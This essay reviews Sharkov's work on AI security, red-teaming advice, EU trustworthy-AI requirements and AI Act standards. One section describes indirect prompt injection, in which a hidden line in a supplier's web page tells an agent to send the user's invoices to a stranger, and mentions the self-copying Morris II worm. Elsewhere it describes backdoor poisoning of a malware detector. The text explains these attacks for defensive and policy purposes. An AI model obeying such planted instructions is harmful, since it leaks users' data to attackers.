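In his 2020 talk for the International Telecommunication Union, Sharkov described the quality of AI as the sum of the quality of its "knowledge", data, technology, and software and hardware, plus cybersecurity. In brackets he added how a business uses the system, with a reference to ethical guidelines. The term "knowledge" probably comes from his years working with expert systems.

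The formula is a good reminder that the model is not the whole product, but adding up the parts is a poor way to score a system. If each of the five main parts is marked out of ten, a system with four tens and a zero for security gets 40, while one with sevens throughout gets 35. Yet an attacker may be able to take over the first system completely. Multiplying the marks, or counting only the lowest, would correctly rank the second system higher.

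The lowest mark is not always right either, because one part can sometimes make up for another, as the cars' memory for signs did for their cameras. A sum also implies that engineers can improve one part without harming the rest, but hardening an image classifier against attack usually makes it less accurate. Listing security separately is odd, since data, software and hardware each need security of their own. Sharkov may have meant the plus signs simply as "and", in which case the slide is a good checklist.

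### Red teams and security from the start

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. One of Sharkov's 2020 slides, headed "AI for Read Team", lists four pieces of advice from MITRE. They are for red teams that test AI, although the heading suggests teams that use it. The team should work independently, keep up with how real attackers operate, maintain a model of the threats to machine learning, and base its recommendations on quantitative evidence.

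Sharkov changed the first point when he abridged it. Rodriguez wanted an AI red team that did not belong to any one government agency or company, and that worked across government, universities and industry. On the slide, Sharkov wrote only that it should "operate independently", which a company could claim of its own staff. Rodriguez's reason was that most AI relies on proprietary algorithms, so the requirement Sharkov left out was also the hard one to meet, because companies would have to give outsiders access.

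The fourth point has held up best. Rodriguez warned that academic measures of attacks are not always relevant to systems in use, and the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% in the car tests is a clear example. MITRE later built a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning so that testers could "work with real threats", as Rodriguez put it in MITRE's announcement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialised development of the older practice of cyber red-teaming, which is another reason to doubt that AI security must start from nothing.

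The argument for building security in from the start also comes from Rodriguez. He said that the web's developers had treated security as "an afterthought", that everyone was still dealing with the consequences, and that it was "not too late" to do better with AI. By the time Sharkov reused the passage in 2023, companies had already built many products on AI, so it was at least partly too late for those products.

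The argument is also more convincing for poisoning than for evasion. Developers cannot build in a complete defence against evasion, because nobody has one, but they can limit early on how much depends on a single model's answer. For poisoning, Vassilev points out that nobody can tell how a model will behave from its weights alone, so scanning them for a backdoor is pointless. He recommends recording where data and models came from and checking that nobody has altered them since. A developer who did not keep those records at the time may be unable to reconstruct them.

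### Instructions hidden in text

Sharkov's slides and papers contain hardly anything on indirect prompt injection, an attack that became important as companies gave language models more to do. It targets AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering email or buying supplies. For example, someone might hide a line in a supplier's web page telling any agent that reads it to send the user's invoices to a stranger. The model receives both the user's request and the page as text and can't reliably tell instructions from information, so it may obey the hidden line. Vassilev warns that attackers can use this method to make an agent run their code or leak private data.

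The 2023 deck comes closest to covering attacks on language models, with a few words about feeding malicious inputs to language-processing systems in a general list of ways to weaponise AI. Its ChatGPT slide covers a different problem, Samsung employees who gave away company secrets themselves. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, which partly explains the brief coverage. By December 2024 MITRE Engenuity (2024), an offshoot of MITRE, was adding generative AI cases to the catalogue, including a worm called Morris II and prompts that make a model copy them and pass them on.

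Hidden instructions can work even when the server, the network and the model are all intact, which supports Sharkov's claim that ordinary security is not enough. They do not fit the usual definition of evasion, because the attacker does not need to keep the change to the input small. Some of the remedies are still old ones, such as limiting the agent's access to what its task requires and having a person approve any payment.

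## From 2021: standards and certification for trustworthy AI

Unless a law or a customer requires it, developers choose whether to record where training data came from or to limit what an agent can reach. In 2021 Sharkov examined how Europe could require such measures and check that companies had taken them.

### From ethics guidelines to standards

The EU expert group on which Sharkov sat published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. *Strategies, Policies, and Standards in the EU* (Sharkov, Todorova and Varbanov, 2021) summarises the guidelines as saying that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and that none of these is enough by itself. Robustness must be social as well as technical, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm.

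Sharkov and colleagues also list the group's seven requirements. In plain terms:

- people stay in control of the system and can oversee it
- the system is technically sound and safe
- it respects privacy, and its makers manage its data well
- people can trace and understand how it reaches its results
- it treats people fairly and does not shut anyone out
- it does good, or at least no harm, to society and the environment
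- someone answers for what it does

Resistance to attack is only one part of the second requirement, which also covers fallback plans, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. In the Sofia deck, Sharkov put all seven requirements under the heading "AI protection, security and robustness", which makes the guidelines look more concerned with security than they are.

Sharkov himself went beyond the guidelines with the equation "Technically Robust AI = Standardization". Outsiders cannot check a claim of robustness until someone has specified what to measure and how, and a law that demands robustness is hard to enforce without that specification. But the equation is not literally true, because a company can follow a poor standard and produce a fragile model, and a careful company can build a robust one without any standard.

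Reproducibility is a good example. An ordinary program should give the same output whenever it gets the same input, but many AI systems make random choices as they run, so their outputs can differ when nothing is wrong. In his 2023 notes on the requirements, Sharkov wrote that the system's behaviour should be reproducible, rather than its output. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) develop a similar idea in more detail in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. Testers would fix the random seeds and software versions to get a baseline, then change the conditions as real use would and report how much the results vary.

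Suppose a malware detector misses 30 files in one sample of 1,000 harmful files and 36 in another. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about five, so the detector has performed consistently. If it missed 90 the second time, something would have changed. However, a detector with a backdoor is also consistent, because it lets the attacker's files through every time. Stable results on ordinary files are therefore weak evidence of security, and testers also need to measure behaviour under attack.

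### Why certification was not ready

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. In September 2021 Sharkov and colleagues asked how anyone would certify that a system met the requirements, and described several obstacles.

One problem was that machine-learning systems are opaque and unpredictable. An assessor cannot check a trained model line by line against a standard and has to judge it from tests. Its makers often cannot foresee which inputs will lead to unsafe results, which also makes it hard to decide who is liable for those results.

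Another problem was that the standards hardly existed. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies besides ETSI, had only just set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. ETSI's group on securing AI had published a few technical reports. Only a few of the standards in progress anywhere dealt with testing, and those were narrow. It was also unclear how AI certification would fit with the EU's existing scheme for certifying cybersecurity, since AI systems are software too.

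The paper adds that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and operators of critical infrastructure had too little say in writing standards, although many of the operators' uses of AI would count as risky. This matters because experts from large companies may write requirements assuming that every organisation has a compliance department.

Finally, the draft Act required training data to be "error-free" and "complete", which Sharkov and colleagues rightly called unrealistic for machine learning. If people label a million files with 99.9% accuracy, a thousand labels are wrong, but most detectors would still work well. The share of errors is also a poor guide to security. In the earlier poisoning example, 20 false labels among about 10,000 files were enough to plant a backdoor, though 99.8% of the data was correct.

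### Regulation before innovation?

The paper concludes that Europe needed AI regulation, standards and ethical compliance more than innovation in AI, a field its authors considered "already quite mature". They also warn there that the cost of complying with the Act would become "yet another unbearable burden" for SMEs. They quote Small Business Standards (SBS), an association that represents small firms in standard-setting, as saying the proposal was likely to "hamper innovation and overburden SMEs".

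Sharkov has ties to organisations that represent small businesses. The DIGITAL SME Alliance put him forward as its expert in 2018, and the programme for ETSI's 2024 security conference lists him under both the Alliance and SBS. The paper's author note mentions neither. Readers should know about these ties because the paper's warning defends small businesses' interests, though the ties do not make the warning wrong.

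The warning is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If proving that a product complies costs €200,000, that is 10% of sales for a company that sells €2 million a year and 0.01% for one that sells €2 billion.

Harmonised standards can reduce this cost. These are European standards, and once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the law. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without such a standard, every provider has to invent its own proof and every assessor has to work out how to judge it. Small firms can least afford that. The claim and the warning are compatible if the standards are in place before the duties apply, but the paper does not state this condition explicitly.

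The comparison with innovation is harder to defend. The authors called the field mature fourteen months before ChatGPT, yet by their own account nobody had good ways to test AI systems. Developing those tests is innovation, and the standards depend on it. They also offered no evidence that Europe had enough innovation, or that more regulation would be worth its cost.

By 2023 the emphasis had changed. In *The European AI Tango*, Todorova, Sharkov and colleagues (2023) report a "mounting chorus" of experts who fear that Europe regulates too much and will fall behind the United States and Asia. They themselves call for a balanced approach and put much of their hope in education, including a master's programme in human-centred AI. Sharkov may have softened his view, but a paper with so many authors is weak evidence that he did.

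Critics have since attacked EU policy from both directions. Philip Meissner, a professor of management, says in ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026) that the AI Act "has not made Europe stronger in AI". Csernatoni's *The EU’s AI Power Play* (2025) warns that loosening the rules risks eroding democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter of norms. She also wants more investment, and The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* reports a view among experts that the EU has used regulation as a substitute for investment. If so, Sharkov and his co-authors posed the wrong choice in 2021, because neither more regulation nor less would supply the missing money.

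### Ten standards and three kinds of risk

In a February 2023 talk for ENISA, Sharkov presented ten standards that the European Commission wanted by 31 October 2024, the date in an early draft of its request. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. These cover much more than technical robustness, so Sharkov understates what standards are for when he equates the two. None of the ten areas is devoted to societal and environmental well-being, one of the seven requirements of 2019.

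Sharkov also raised the choice between general rules for all AI and separate rules for each sector. Under general rules, a company doesn't have to learn new terms for every market, but no single pass mark is sensible for every sector. Bisconti and Galisai note that a miss rate acceptable in moderating online content would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would have general standards define the tests and sector standards set the thresholds. AI systems in hospitals and on trains could then undergo the same kind of robustness test with different limits.

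His third point was that risk depends on the use, the data and the technology. For example, the Sofia deck lists ranking emergency calls by urgency as a high-risk use.

Using the system carries a severe risk. If it ranks a heart attack below a sprained ankle, the patient may die before anyone notices the mistake. The same speech software would do little harm if it were used to take restaurant bookings.

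The training data brings other risks. The system learns from recordings of past calls, which contain health details that could leak. If few of the recorded callers had a strong regional accent, the system may misjudge callers who have one. If the dispatchers' case notes serve as labels, anyone who can edit them can poison the training data.

A large neural network may detect distress in a caller's voice, but an attacker may be able to fool it with altered sound, and nobody can fully explain its rankings. A short decision tree, which is a learned sequence of yes-or-no questions, would be easier to check.

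Replacing the network with the tree would reduce the technology risk, but most of the data risk would remain, and a bad ranking could still lead to deaths. Averaging the three risks into one score would hide this. The AI Act decides which systems are high-risk mainly by their intended use, so the call-ranking system would be high-risk with either technology. The Act then addresses data and technology through its requirements for high-risk systems.

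### How to test a high-risk system

When the Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023, it set a later deadline of 30 April 2025. A slide in the Sofia deck that October says the Act makes testing and monitoring of high-risk AI mandatory, then adds, "But everyone is confused on how to do it properly!" The slide calls for quality assurance frameworks, easy-to-use tools and outside audits. Sharkov may have borrowed the wording, like much else in the deck. The Act was also still a draft, so testing and monitoring were not yet mandatory.

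The complaint was fair, and later interviews support it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. It finds significant practical hurdles to applying the Act, including slow work on standards.

The call for outside audits has only partly succeeded. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July 2026 amendments to the Act, makes clear that AI built into a regulated product does not automatically need an outside assessor. The manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards instead where the product's own law allows it. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, the amendments' scheme for designating outside assessors currently covers only biometric systems. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can therefore do its own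 assessment, so the quality of the standards matters even more.

### What the law requires, and from when

The Act became law in 2024. Its current text no longer demands perfect data (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, which marks the changes). Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its purpose. This meets the 2021 paper's objection, but many others had objected too, so there is no reason to credit the paper with the change.

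Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Sharkov's view that AI needs more than ordinary cybersecurity is now part of EU law. However, the article does not specify how much protection is appropriate.

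The European Union's amending regulation also deals with part of the overlap that worried Sharkov and his co-authors. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. For example, a declaration about passwords and updates would not cover poisoned training data.

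A standard that would make Article 15 more precise is not yet finished. JTC 21 missed the deadline of 30 April 2025 by a wide margin. DIN, the German standards body, says its project on the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, began on 5 November 2024, less than six months before the whole set of standards was due. The draft covers poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and offers objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is good enough, which is the guidance Sharkov said was missing in 2023. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft went out for public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date.

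To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would then leave any comments from the enquiry for the standard's next version. The law firm CMS reports that critics say shorter procedures and a smaller drafting group weaken consensus. Small firms have particular reason to worry, since they were already under-represented when the drafting group was larger.

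At the end of July 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 on quality management, the first standard written to support the Act. The published standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and had it cited in the Official Journal.

Lawmakers had by then postponed the duties. Ten months before they were to apply, Sebastiano Toffaletti, the DIGITAL SME Alliance's secretary general, argued in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that companies still lacked the tools to comply, including the standards. The European Union accepted much of this argument in its amending regulation, which attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to delays with standards and national authorities. The regulation moves the main high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and to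 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also lets all SMEs use a simpler form of quality management, which the Act had reserved for the smallest firms.

This supports the 2021 warning better than the claim that Europe needed regulation more than innovation. Small firms faced a law with fixed dates and no agreed way to comply with it.

However, the delay weakens security. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without having to satisfy Article 15. The rule may also discourage providers from redesigning a weak model, because the full requirements would apply after a significant change.

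### ETSI's security standards

ETSI moved faster than JTC 21. Its committee TC SAI had issued 16 publications in about 18 months by May 2025, according to the committee's chair, Cadzow (2025). One of them, the 2025 technical specification TS 104 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and grew out of a British government code of practice. ETSI then turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* dates the standard to December 2025.

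Both documents have 13 principles, arranged by five stages in a system's life:

| Stage | What the principles ask for |
|---|---|
| Design | Make staff aware of threats; design for security as well as performance; assess and manage risks; keep people responsible |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test |
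| Deployment | Tell users and others affected what they need to know |
| Maintenance | Issue security updates; monitor behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

The principles apply "secure by design", the idea of building security in from the start, and extend it to the end of a system's life. Disposal matters for the malware detector, for instance, because an attacker could use a discarded copy to practise evading it in private.

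EN 304 223 also covers indirect prompt injection, an attack using hidden instructions that Sharkov largely left out of his slides and that Article 15 does not name. But it does not replace prEN 18282. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the standards supporting the Act, and a company that follows EN 304 223 is not presumed to comply with the Act unless the EU cites the standard for that purpose. Its baseline principles also do not specify how often a particular detector may fail.

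Sharkov's documented role in this work is organisational and does not show that he drafted TS 104 223 or EN 304 223. He is a vice-chair of TC SAI, and the programme for ETSI's October 2024 conference lists him as chair of both sessions on AI security. One session covered AI as a general platform and the other covered AI in particular applications, a division much like the choice he had described to ENISA. In the first, Issy Hall of the British science ministry spoke about ETSI's role in standardising AI security.

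A year later he served on the programme committee and chaired a session on zero trust, according to ETSI's 2025 conference programme. Zero trust means checking every request on a network, even one that comes from inside. The idea suits AI agents because an agent that follows a hidden instruction is already inside the network and holds valid credentials. One of the session's four talks, by Xin Kang of Huawei, was about designing networks for AI agents.
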